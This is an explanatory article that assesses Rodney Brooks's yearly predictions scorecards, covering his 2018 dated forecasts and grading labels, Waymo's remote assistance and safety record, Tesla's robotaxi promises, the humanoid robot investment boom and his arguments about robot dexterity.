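# Rodney Brooks's 2025 predictions scorecard on Waymo, Tesla, humanoid robots and language models

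## What Brooks predicted in 2018 and how he grades it

Rodney Brooks's predictions scorecard is a yearly blog post in which the roboticist grades his own forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), and human spaceflight. He published the forecasts, with years attached, in *My Dated Predictions* (2018) on January 1, 2018, and promised to review them every January 1 until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. The seventh review, Brooks (2025), appeared on January 1, 2025 and covers 2024. That year, driverless taxis from Google's company Waymo became a common sight in San Francisco, General Motors shut down Waymo's competitor Cruise, and investors put large sums into humanoid robots and the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

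By 2018, Brooks had worked in AI for more than forty years. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and, according to the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003. He then became founding director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and held that post until 2007. He has started six companies, including iRobot, which makes floor-cleaning robots for homes, and Rethink Robotics, which built factory robots. He is now co-founder and chief technology officer of Robust.AI, according to a column on the syndication site ArcaMax.

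That last job gives him a commercial stake in the argument. Robust.AI sells wheeled robots to warehouses, so it competes with anyone selling humanoids for warehouse work. Brooks (2023) says its robots navigate by camera and do all their computing on board. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) contrasts Waymo's reliance on remote staff with Robust.AI's robots, which run without any. The standard he applies to Waymo is therefore also a selling point of his own product. This doesn't make him wrong, and few critics of robot demonstrations have shipped as many robots.

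### The list and its labels

The 2018 list has three tables, with 18 rows on cars, 14 on robotics and AI, and 11 on space. To choose his dates, Brooks asked how much of a technology already existed. If nobody had shown it working even in a laboratory, he put it a long way off, even if physics allowed it. If only prototypes existed, he did not expect it much sooner. If versions were already in wide use and the remaining work was evolutionary, he thought it might come fairly soon, provided people wanted it. He considered electric cars and reusable rockets "easy" because engineers could build on a century of car-making and 75 years of liquid-fuelled rockets. He considered flying cars hard, along with the hyperloop, a scheme to send passenger capsules through long tubes at hundreds of miles an hour.

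Each date carries a label. NET, "no earlier than", means the event will not happen before the given year. Brooks gave NET 2023 to a profitable parking garage where drivers leave their cars at the entrance and the cars park themselves. None opened before then, and Brooks (2023) marked the prediction correct in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*. BY means the event will have happened by the given year. Brooks gave BY 2018 to the next private suborbital flight with people aboard, and Virgin Galactic flew it on December 13 of that year. NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Brooks gave it to regular hyperloop service between two cities, and in January 2024 he declared that prediction correct 26 years early because no operating company was still working on the idea.

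A few predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together set a window. Brooks expected suborbital tourist flights to happen more than once a week NET 2022 and BY 2026. The NET date held, but the BY date failed when, in January 2026, the rocket company Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years.

Brooks grades his predictions by colour. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) defines green as accurate, red as too pessimistic and blue as too optimistic. A paler blue marks a NET prediction that he had rightly graded green but whose event still had not happened years later. He adds dated comments each January and says that he has never altered the predictions themselves, but one date did change. The 2018 post and the 2021 scorecard both give NET 2022 for the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limited hours, while the tables from 2022 on show NET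 2021. This looks like a copying slip and does not affect his grade.

The bigger weakness is in the labels. A NET prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, and 34 of the 43 rows have no BY date. If technology had stood still after 2018, Brooks would have got nearly all of those 34 right. Brooks (2022) noticed this problem himself in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, where he observed that nobody was working on the self-parking garage or on special freeway lanes for driverless cars, and asked whether he deserved credit for saying they would not arrive soon.

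In his defence, "not yet" was a bold prediction about self-driving cars in 2018. Brooks keeps a chart of forecasts he collected from industry executives in 2017, and as of January 2025 every one whose date had passed was wrong. A NET date is much more informative when prominent people with money at stake are predicting earlier dates than when nobody is trying to build the technology.

Brooks attached no probabilities to the list. In 2018 a reader who wanted to post the questions on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether each date marked the point of 50% confidence, and Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" that nothing labelled NET would come early. Because he gave every NET date the same confidence, the predictions can't be scored for calibration, which means checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. By January 2021 he had been wrong about one of them.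 He had predicted that venture capitalists would not see through pitches of the form "X + Deep Learning" before 2021, and he conceded that they had. (Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was and remains the dominant method in AI.) Two years later Brooks counted 14 accurate predictions and that one miss.

### What counts as driverless

Much of the grading depends on what "driverless" means, which Brooks did not define in 2018. He did define "flying car" that year, as a vehicle that could go anywhere a car can go, needed no pilot's licence, and could cover 100 miles with much of the trip in the air. He did not mention remote operators of cars, but he wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" and not demonstrations. Read strictly, that means a driverless taxi service counts only if its owner earns money from it.

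Brooks added the rule about remote humans a year later, in a comment of January 2019, where he wrote that driverless meant "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". Waymo had not yet begun carrying passengers in cars with no one else aboard, so he did not add the rule to avoid conceding a prediction. But "operating it remotely" most naturally describes teleoperation, in which a remote person steers. Waymo uses remote assistance, in which a remote person gives advice and the car keeps control of steering, braking and speed. By January 2021 Brooks was treating a remote overseer as enough to disqualify a service, and a year later he wrote that in 2018 the term had meant nobody in the loop at all, not even at a company office. He may well be right about how people used the word, but his written rule became stricter while the cars were improving.

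In January 2025 Brooks added a grade, "hemming and hawing", for events that look like what he predicted but in his view aren't what the companies promised, mostly because humans are still helping out of sight. He needed it for Waymo's San Francisco service, which resembles one he had labelled NET 2032. The grade applies only when an event seems to have come early, so it affects only predictions that would otherwise turn red. The paler blue works in the other direction, marking down predictions that were correct but too hopeful, though they still count as correct.

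Brooks writes the predictions, interprets the ambiguous ones and grades them all. He has sometimes been generous to himself. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2021 he decided that "we are there" because outlets such as *The Economist* had accepted that the technology was oversold, which is different from saying its era was over. He had told a commenter in 2018 that he meant the hype would burst, not the method. That supports his grade a little, but the hype did not burst either. He has also ruled against himself, as with the venture capitalists, and he publishes enough of his reasoning for anyone to regrade the list.

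The January 2025 scorecard drew 185 comments on Hacker News, in a thread linked from the forum's later discussion page, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. Some newspaper coverage was less critical than an examiner would be. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) recommended the previous scorecard as a corrective to technology promoters' promises.

### Four errors behind the hype

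Brooks thinks people overrate new technology for recurring reasons, and in the 2025 scorecard he picks out four from the list of seven "deadly sins" he published in 2017.

One error is to mistake performance for competence. When a person does a task well, we can guess what else that person can do, but the same kind of guess misleads us about machines. Brooks gave the example of a person discussing a medical scan, who could surely also look out of the window and describe the weather, whereas an AI system that handles the scan may not be able to. The example is dated, since chatbots now describe photographs of most things, but the warning about inferring one skill from another still applies.

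People also treat technology as magic. If they do not know how a technology works, they cannot know its limits, so they imagine it has none. Brooks's example is Isaac Newton, who spent half his working life on alchemy because he had no way of knowing that chemistry cannot change the nucleus of an atom.

"Exponentialism" is the belief that other technologies will improve through regular doublings, as computer chips did under Moore's law. Brooks explains that chips could improve this way because the currents that represented ones and zeros in the 1960s were many orders of magnitude larger than they needed to be, so engineers could halve them again and again. There is no reason to expect the same pattern from a technology without that slack.

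Finally, people overestimate the speed of deployment. The internet's original addressing system allowed only about four billion addresses, and by 1996 engineers had defined a replacement, IPv6. The two systems were to run side by side for two years, until about 2003. In 2024 the old system still carried more than half of all traffic. Brooks admitted in 2018 that, by his own rules of thumb, he would have expected the changeover around 2010.

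These four errors persuasively explain why forecasts tend to be too optimistic, but they don't show that any particular forecast is wrong. One could have cited the same errors against a technology that went on to spread quickly. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) names SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as the thing he missed. It had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later. A year before that scorecard, he had fairly pointed out that launches rose steeply only after about ten years of flying, but he did not foresee the rise.

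In August 2026, Brooks wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new software takes twenty years or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes over fifty. A reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years for generative AI. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and came from a wish to live in a special age. That is a claim about the reader's motives, and Brooks gave no data on how fast people are taking up AI, although this can be measured.

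### Other results, and the end of the long tables

On topics other than taxis, humanoids and language models, Brooks mostly judges his predictions to have been too optimistic. Enthusiasts called him a pessimist for predicting that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, but their share was 8.9% in the third quarter of 2024. "Flying car" now means an electric helicopter with many rotors that cannot drive on roads. He marked his prediction that cargo would reach Mars no earlier than 2026 as correct a year early, because nobody had launched any in time to arrive in 2025.

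By then few due dates remained. In January 2025 Brooks promised a new set of predictions, centred on 2026 to 2036, with enough dates to show how accurate he had been. The five predictions he posted on social media on March 26, 2025 have only one date, a shared deadline of January 1, 2036. Brooks (2025) repeated them on his blog in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. They cover quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, new kinds of neural computation and language models. At least one could clearly be proved wrong. Brooks says that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, so a large and profitable Tesla service would refute him. It is harder to say what would refute his forecast that robot dexterity "will remain pathetic" compared with that of human hands.

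In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks judged that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well but were, overall, "a little too optimistic". He retired the long tables in July 2026, after ruling on seven more predictions before their dates. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He relaxed his definition to count services with remote assistance, but still concluded that they would not reach that many cities in time. Nineteen predictions remain open. Five of these are NIML ("not in my lifetime"), and the rest fall due in 2030 or later.

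## Driverless taxis: Waymo's expansion and Tesla's promises

Waymo gave 4 million rides in 2024, according to an email Brooks received as a customer. It was carrying passengers in parts of San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and it raised $5.6 billion to expand to Austin and Atlanta and start operating in Tokyo. Brooks called this "expensive expansion". He guessed that Waymo had already spent well over $10 billion in 15 years.

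Waymo's main rival was Cruise, a company owned by General Motors (GM) that ran a similar service in San Francisco until October 2023. That month, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the person, as a human driver probably would have, but then dragged the person about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless operations. In December 2024, GM closed the business after nearly a decade and $10 billion, citing competition and the time and money it would take to grow.

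Brooks had ridden with both Cruise and Waymo. He took almost 40 rides with Cruise, and on the last one he briefly feared for his life when the car froze in front of an oncoming vehicle. He mostly felt safe in Waymo's cars, but complained that they were slower than an Uber and sometimes dropped him half a block from home in the rain. While driving his own car, he saw Waymos take turns properly at four-way stops, but he also saw a workman jump in front of one because it was ignoring his stop sign.

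### Eight years early

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area, would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He still did not mark the prediction wrong, writing that humans were in the loop and that regular users knew the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped.

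The complaint about stopping places fits the 2018 wording better, since that prediction was about arbitrary locations, but it is a weak objection. A car that chooses where to stop, half a block away, is much closer to an Uber than to a service with the fixed, bus-like stops of Brooks's easier prediction. The remote helpers do not disqualify Waymo under his written rule of 2019, since they advise the cars rather than operate them.

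Brooks has an economic reason for caring about the helpers. A driverless taxi was supposed to be cheap because nobody had to pay a driver, and every person on call reduces that saving. The size of the reduction depends on how often the cars need help and what the help costs.

### How often people step in

Brooks wrote in January 2025 that, according to "the reports", remote staff send advice to these cars every one to two miles. Waymo has not published a rate, and the nearest published figures concern Cruise. Brooks (2024) quoted a New York Times story in which workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles to help Cruise's cars. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023) gave the interval as 4 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the Times had counted how often a car opened a remote assistance session. He said the cars resolved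 many of these before anyone looked, and that staff were assisting 2 to 4% of the time.

So Brooks's figure is higher than even the Cruise figures in these reports, and he applied it to an industry that by then was mostly Waymo. *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III* (Brooks, 2023) also apparently mistook a share of time for a share of rides when it put Cruise's interventions at "almost 5 percent of the rides". With a session every few miles, most rides would have had one. In January 2026 he changed the rate to "every few miles" without explaining why.

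Better evidence came in February 2026, after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied on February 17 that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time. They support more than 3,000 cars, which together drive over 4 million miles a week. No agent watches a particular car. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and the next free agent answers, usually within seconds, while the car keeps driving. The software can reject the advice, and McNamara says it resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Agents cannot steer the cars, but Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road. The company says nobody has used it outside training.

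McNamara declined to give the rate of requests, calling it a trade secret. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven companies had refused to give theirs. One of them, May Mobility, argued that the numbers could mislead because companies have no standard way of counting. That is a fair objection to ranking companies by their rates, but a poor reason to publish nothing. Without published rates, critics like Brooks have to work from old stories about Cruise.

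Waymo's staffing figures allow a rough check. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet drives about 340 miles for each agent-hour. If the cars requested help every one to two miles, each agent would get a request every 11 to 21 seconds, without a break. However, the staffing figures date from a year after Brooks wrote, and Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen over time. The calculation also averages busy and quiet hours together. Seventy agents could cope with that many requests if the cars resolved most of them themselves. Brooks may therefore be right about how often the cars ask for help, but he wrote that a person sends advice that often, which is very unlikely.

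The claim that agents send advice "every few miles" is harder to dismiss. If each answer takes 30 seconds and agents spend half their time answering, they would send advice about once every six miles. Both inputs are guesses, and only Waymo could provide the actual figures.

The same figures count against Brooks's March 2025 prediction that the rate of human intervention would determine whether self-driving cars make a profit. The agents' hours come to about 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 paid trips a week. At an assumed cost of $40 an hour, that is about $1.20 per trip, and half of the agents work in the Philippines, where wages are lower. Waymo also pays for mechanics, cleaners, depots and charging. Brooks points to gig workers who get around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which is as much as remote assistance costs for more than a dozen trips.

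### Is it Level 4?

A Level 4 self-driving car does all the driving within set areas and conditions and needs nobody to take over. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that a service with remote helpers is "somewhat less than that". J3016, the standard that defines the levels, does not support him. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) gives the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is Level 4 if a remote person sends instructions and it carries out the manoeuvre itself, but Level 3 if the person steers it around the obstacle with a joystick. This guidance came three years after Brooks made his list, so it doesn't establish what people meant by "driverless" in 2018.

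Specialists disagree about how to apply the standard. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He thinks one could say the car drops to Level 2, where a human shares the task, while it gets that help. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, compares the agents to the dispatchers taxi drivers radio when unsure. This comparison makes the cars seem more capable than they are, because a taxi driver who can't reach the dispatcher still knows what to do at a broken traffic light.

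On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco tested that. Waymo's software could treat dark signals as four-way stops, but it sometimes asked a human to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith would classify a car by what it does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop, it is Level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably Level 3.

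Brooks's criticism is strongest here, because a low average rate of requests matters little if every car needs help in the same hour. He asked what would happen after an earthquake. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about outages so they could proceed more decisively.

Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The car's software can reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the violation.

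### The safety record

In the 2025 scorecard, Brooks wrote that the promise of safer driving was "not holding up with real data". Most of his evidence concerned companies other than Waymo. He described an electric-car maker whose software switched itself off just before impact, and Cruise vehicles that stopped abruptly when a collision looked likely. On Waymo, he cited a federal investigation into collisions with objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles.

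By then, data on Waymo suggested the opposite. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.14 million miles with no driver, up to October 2023. Waymo's cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. That is 85% fewer, though it amounts to only about three crashes where human drivers would have had 20. The researchers worked for Waymo, but they took the crash data from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the paper.

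A larger study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re appeared shortly before the scorecard. They found about 90% fewer claims for injury and property damage over 25.3 million miles, according to NBC Bay Area. Because Waymo took part, this study was not fully independent either.

Brooks objected that all self-driving vehicles together had covered 70 million miles, less than 1% of what Americans drive in a day, but the relevant comparison is with the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. At the human rate that Kusano and colleagues used, human drivers would have about 70 injury crashes in 25 million miles, which is enough to show a large difference. Brooks was right about deaths, however. Americans drive almost 9 billion miles a day and about 40,000 of them die on the roads each year, or roughly one for every 80 million miles, so Waymo's mileage in 2024 was too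 low to show whether its death rate was higher or lower than that of human drivers.

The later figures are similar. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Driverless Cars Are Better Than Humans At Avoiding Crashes* relayed that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists over 56.7 million miles. McNamara's letter gives 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over 127 million miles. These are Waymo's analyses, and IIHS, the US insurance industry's road-safety institute, points out that no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. Even so, Brooks's sentence was wrong about Waymo when he wrote it.

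Brooks also raised a danger that crash statistics do not capture. Groups of men had followed Waymos with women inside and harassed the women when they got out. A woman driving herself could choose not to stop, but a Waymo will let her out on a public street at the end of the trip.

### The two-year ultimatum

Brooks argued that Waymo could raise the money to serve every large American city within 10 to 20 years only if it expanded fast enough, took enough business from taxis, Uber and Lyft, and came close to making a profit. If it did not meet these conditions "in the next two years" (by the end of December 2026), he thought large-scale use of "watered down autonomy" would not happen for at least a decade or two.

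Waymo has easily met the requirement for growth. It served three cities when Brooks wrote, five a year later and, according to news reports, 14 in September 2026. Brooks had expected ten by the end of that year. Waymo's weekly rides rose from an average of about 77,000 in 2024 to over 400,000 in February 2026.

It is still unknown whether Waymo's fares cover the cost of its cars. Brooks put the company's annualized revenue at about $350 million at the end of 2025, when it was considering a stock-market listing at a value of around $100 billion. At 400,000 trips a week, that is roughly $17 a trip. The fleet drives about ten miles for every paid trip, some of them without a passenger. McNamara's letter does not give the share of empty miles, but it must be large if a typical taxi ride is only a few miles, as Brooks assumes.

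On May 19, 2026, Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents. Brooks blames its cars for an hours-long traffic jam across the north of San Francisco on July 4, when crowds came to watch the fireworks. These are serious problems for a company that wants to be part of a city's transport system, but they look nothing like the collapse Brooks warned of.

Brooks's NET 2028 forecast for 50 cities looks safe. Waymo added about eight cities between February and September 2026, a little over one a month. To prove him wrong, it would need to add 36 more by the end of 2027, more than twice that pace. Brooks used a relaxed definition to rule on the forecast early, which didn't affect the result because 50 cities were out of reach anyway. But by the same definition, Waymo beat his NET 2032 date by years.

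### Tesla, and the claim that only two companies matter

In his March 2025 prediction, Brooks named Waymo and Zoox and added, "No one else matters." Zoox was a generous choice, because at the end of 2025 it was giving free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In July 2026 Brooks still considered it "not really available to the public".

Leaving out Tesla was bolder. In October 2024, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, presented a taxi called the Cybercab on a Hollywood studio lot. Brooks wrote that people were remotely controlling both the cars and the humanoid robots at the show, though the Reuters story he recommends gives no details of the demonstrations. Musk said Tesla expected to start "fully autonomous unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year". FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which needs constant supervision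 despite its name. By Brooks's count, this was the eleventh year in a row that Musk had promised the same milestone for the following year.

Tesla had also marketed the software by saying that owners could send their cars out to work as taxis. In 2018, Brooks predicted that such dual-use services would operate in ten cities no earlier than 2025. When Musk announced a purpose-built taxi instead, Brooks admitted that he "got suckered by his hype" and said dual-use services were unlikely before 2050.

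Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat to intervene. Brooks counted 30 cars at first and at least seven accidents by October. Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, then cut that to a doubling of the fleet. He had also named six more cities for 2025, but the service reached none of them. In its reply to Markey, Tesla nevertheless describes the Austin operation as "fully autonomous", while also disclosing that remote staff can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 mph.

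Early in 2026 Tesla paused the few rides it had been giving without a monitor. In July Brooks wrote that every Tesla taxi still had a human driver in it or in a chase car. His decision to leave Tesla out has held up so far, but the prediction runs until 2036. Tesla builds its own cars in large numbers, while Waymo relies on other manufacturers, so Tesla could expand much faster than Waymo has if its software ever works without supervision.

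## Humanoid robots and the investment boom

Tesla also showed Optimus, its humanoid robot, at the October 2024 event where it presented the Cybercab. Brooks writes that staff kept guests at a distance while the robots walked out. Once the robots stopped, guests could go up and talk to them, believing that an AI was answering, but the voice was that of a remote human operator. In March 2023, Brooks had seen a waitress at a cocktail party staring at a humanoid that was mixing drinks. She said "Thank God" when he told her that a person was controlling it.

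Investors were more enthusiastic. In February 2024, Gurman and Tan (2024) reported in *Jeff Bezos and Nvidia join OpenAI and Microsoft* that the startup Figure was raising about $675 million, at a valuation of roughly $2 billion before the new money. The Norwegian firm 1X raised $100 million in the first half of the year, according to Androguider's *Robotics Investments Gain Momentum After Post-Pandemic Slowdown* (2024). CB Insights' *Year of the humanoid* (2025) counted 40 humanoid deals in 2024, 43% more than in 2023. Figure's round made up most of the money raised in those deals, so the total must have been below $1.35 billion.

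Humanoid robot companies promised a machine that could take over human jobs as they exist now. In *Figure vs Apptronik vs Agility Robotics*, Asplund bases the business case on improvements in motors, sensors and AI, and on a possible shortage of 2.1 million workers in American manufacturing by 2030. Asplund adds that a robot with a human shape can work in an existing factory without an expensive refit. Figure's chief executive argued that one humanoid could do the work of millions of specialised robots. In 2025 Musk said Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. When Brooks was raising money for his wheeled warehouse robots, venture capitalists asked him why he bothered, since humanoids would take over most human jobs in two years.

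The boom has grown since. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the humanoid robotics market* counts $4.3 billion in 21 deals from the start of 2025 to March 2026, including more than $1 billion for Figure in one round. Asplund puts Figure's valuation at $39 billion, almost 20 times what it was in 2024. Faisal's (2026) *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* reports that the investment firm F-Prime recorded $22.1 billion in funding for robotics of all kinds in 2025 and $50.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

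Brooks wrote in January 2025 that the "humanoid fever" would break and the money would disappear, but he gave no date. A year later he thought the fever was "starting to crack at the edges", because the Wall Street Journal had reported that founders were playing down their own industry. One of them compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer, but investors don't seem to have been deterred.

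### What a human shape promises

Brooks's first law of robotics is that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is". People will accept the robot only if it keeps that promise or does slightly better. They expect very little of a disc that cleans floors, but a robot that looks like a person seems to promise everything a person can do. Brooks considers this a case of mistaking performance for competence, in which people assume the competence before the robot has performed at all.

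The law helps to explain who is buying humanoids. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, over 60% of them for entertainment, performances, data collection and research. A robot on stage mainly has to look human, so it can easily do what its appearance promises. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, adds that 19% went to guiding visitors and serving shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter and attributes most of the growth to parks, shops and other public places.

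Research firms disagree on these shares. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a rival firm, SAG, which put industrial and commercial uses above 70% in the same six months. Counterpoint's figure is only 37%, even counting its shop and guide robots as commercial. IDC (2026) is closer to Counterpoint, with more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

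Even by Counterpoint's lower figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in half a year. Yang reports that AgiBot's robots are working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and that one of Galbot's passed its acceptance test at the battery maker CATL in March 2026. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that he was the only person who had deployed humanoids at scale to do real work. He meant Baxter and Sawyer, the robots with arms but no legs that Rethink sold by the thousand between 2012 and 2018. His claim already looks out of date, though some of the new factory robots are still in pilot projects.

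### Ten years for every nine

According to Brooks's third law, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine. A robot that does 1,000 tasks a day will fail about once a day at 99.9%, once in 10 days at 99.99% and once in 100 days at 99.999%. Brooks says real work needs four, five or six nines. In January 2025 he thought humanoids had barely reached the demonstration stage, so by his rule they would need at least 30 years to reach five nines, which puts that in the mid-2050s.

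This is a rule of thumb from a long career, and self-driving cars fit only half of it. Brooks first rode in one of Google's cars in 2012, and 12 years later the company had a busy taxi service, roughly as the law suggests. But at the rate of injury crashes that Kusano and colleagues found up to October 2023, even a 20-mile trip would end in an injury crash only about once in 120,000 times, which is five nines of reliability in 11 years. The cars are far less reliable if a request for remote help counts as a failure, so whether the law seems to hold depends on what is counted.

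The law also measures progress in years, but the number of attempts may matter more. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, engineers need to see about 300,000 attempts without a failure. One robot doing 1,000 tasks a day would need 300 days, while 1,000 robots would need about a third of a day. By the same arithmetic, engineers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to establish the "99.9% success" attributed to RoboForce in a December 2026 headline on HumanoidMegaHub. A large fleet can reveal rare failures quickly, but fixing them can still take years, particularly if the robots need better hands.

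Not every job needs 99.999% reliability. Beer (2026) reports in *AI Is Getting a Body* that Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic crates) at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. At 99.9% reliability, it would have failed with about 100 of them, which a warehouse could probably tolerate if someone were around to pick up the crates. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in a robot that lifts patients out of bed, since it would drop one in every thousand.

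### Learning to use hands

*Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is ‘pure fantasy’* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Brooks published a long essay on September 26, 2025, arguing that current training methods will not produce skilled robot hands. The gripper with two parallel fingers, developed in the mid-1960s, is still the most common robot hand. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work.

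Figure and Tesla hope to teach robots dexterity by recording people doing everyday tasks and training a neural network to reproduce the movements. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks objects that this is the wrong data because it leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 at each fingertip, and the muscles and tendons also sense force. In an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After he numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

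Supporters of the data approach point out that it has worked for speech, images and language. Brooks replies that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same pattern everywhere in the picture. Language models receive text already divided into words and parts of words. We have no comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back.

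Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most systems learn a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan of smaller tasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. He is less sure of a third argument, that learning may not be the right approach at all.

Brooks's own example of language models weakens his case. He admits that researchers, himself included, wrongly expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could use language well. Perhaps robots can do without touch in the same way. The match experiment doesn't settle this, because the woman did light the match, and she had learned to use her hands with feeling in them and had no time to learn another way. A reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity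 is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that no camera can help a hand find the right object at the bottom of a bag.

Another reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and other sensors in place of touch. Brooks did not object to this, only to the claim that ordinary cameras are enough. His argument is therefore narrower than the essay's title. He praises work at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres from their own. The person moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the forces on the robot hand's joints, while the hand's touch sensors record the contact.

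Published successes in robot learning may also sound more practical than they are. Brooks recommends a survey called *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, but warns that the "real-world successes" in its subtitle are laboratory demonstrations on physical robots, not products that customers pay for. His colleague Benjie Holson estimates from companies' videos that their robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels. Holson has proposed harder tests, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

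Brooks's formal prediction is that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic" compared with that of human hands after 2036. He has since added that it may "improve markedly" and still be pathetic, which makes the prediction harder to prove wrong. In the essay, he makes the riskier forecast that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

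### Rent, wages and the price of motors

Agility may be the first company to prove that forecast wrong. According to Beer, its robot Digit has worked eight-hour shifts at a bearing factory in South Carolina since early 2025. Customers rent the robots. In its material for investors, Agility assumes a fee of about $8,500 a month, compared with $30 an hour for a human worker. If a robot works 40 hours a week, the fee comes to about $49 an hour, so the customer loses money. With two shifts a day, it comes to about $25 an hour, and the customer saves a little if the robot does as much work as a person. Agility puts its own running costs at $10 to $12 an hour. Beer gives less weight to the company's figures because Agility is preparing to list its shares.

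The Chinese manufacturer Unitree is already profitable. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, puts Unitree's profit for the first nine months of 2026 at 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion. Yang identifies research and education as Unitree's strongest market, so the company can profit from selling robots to laboratories without showing that they are worth their cost in a factory.

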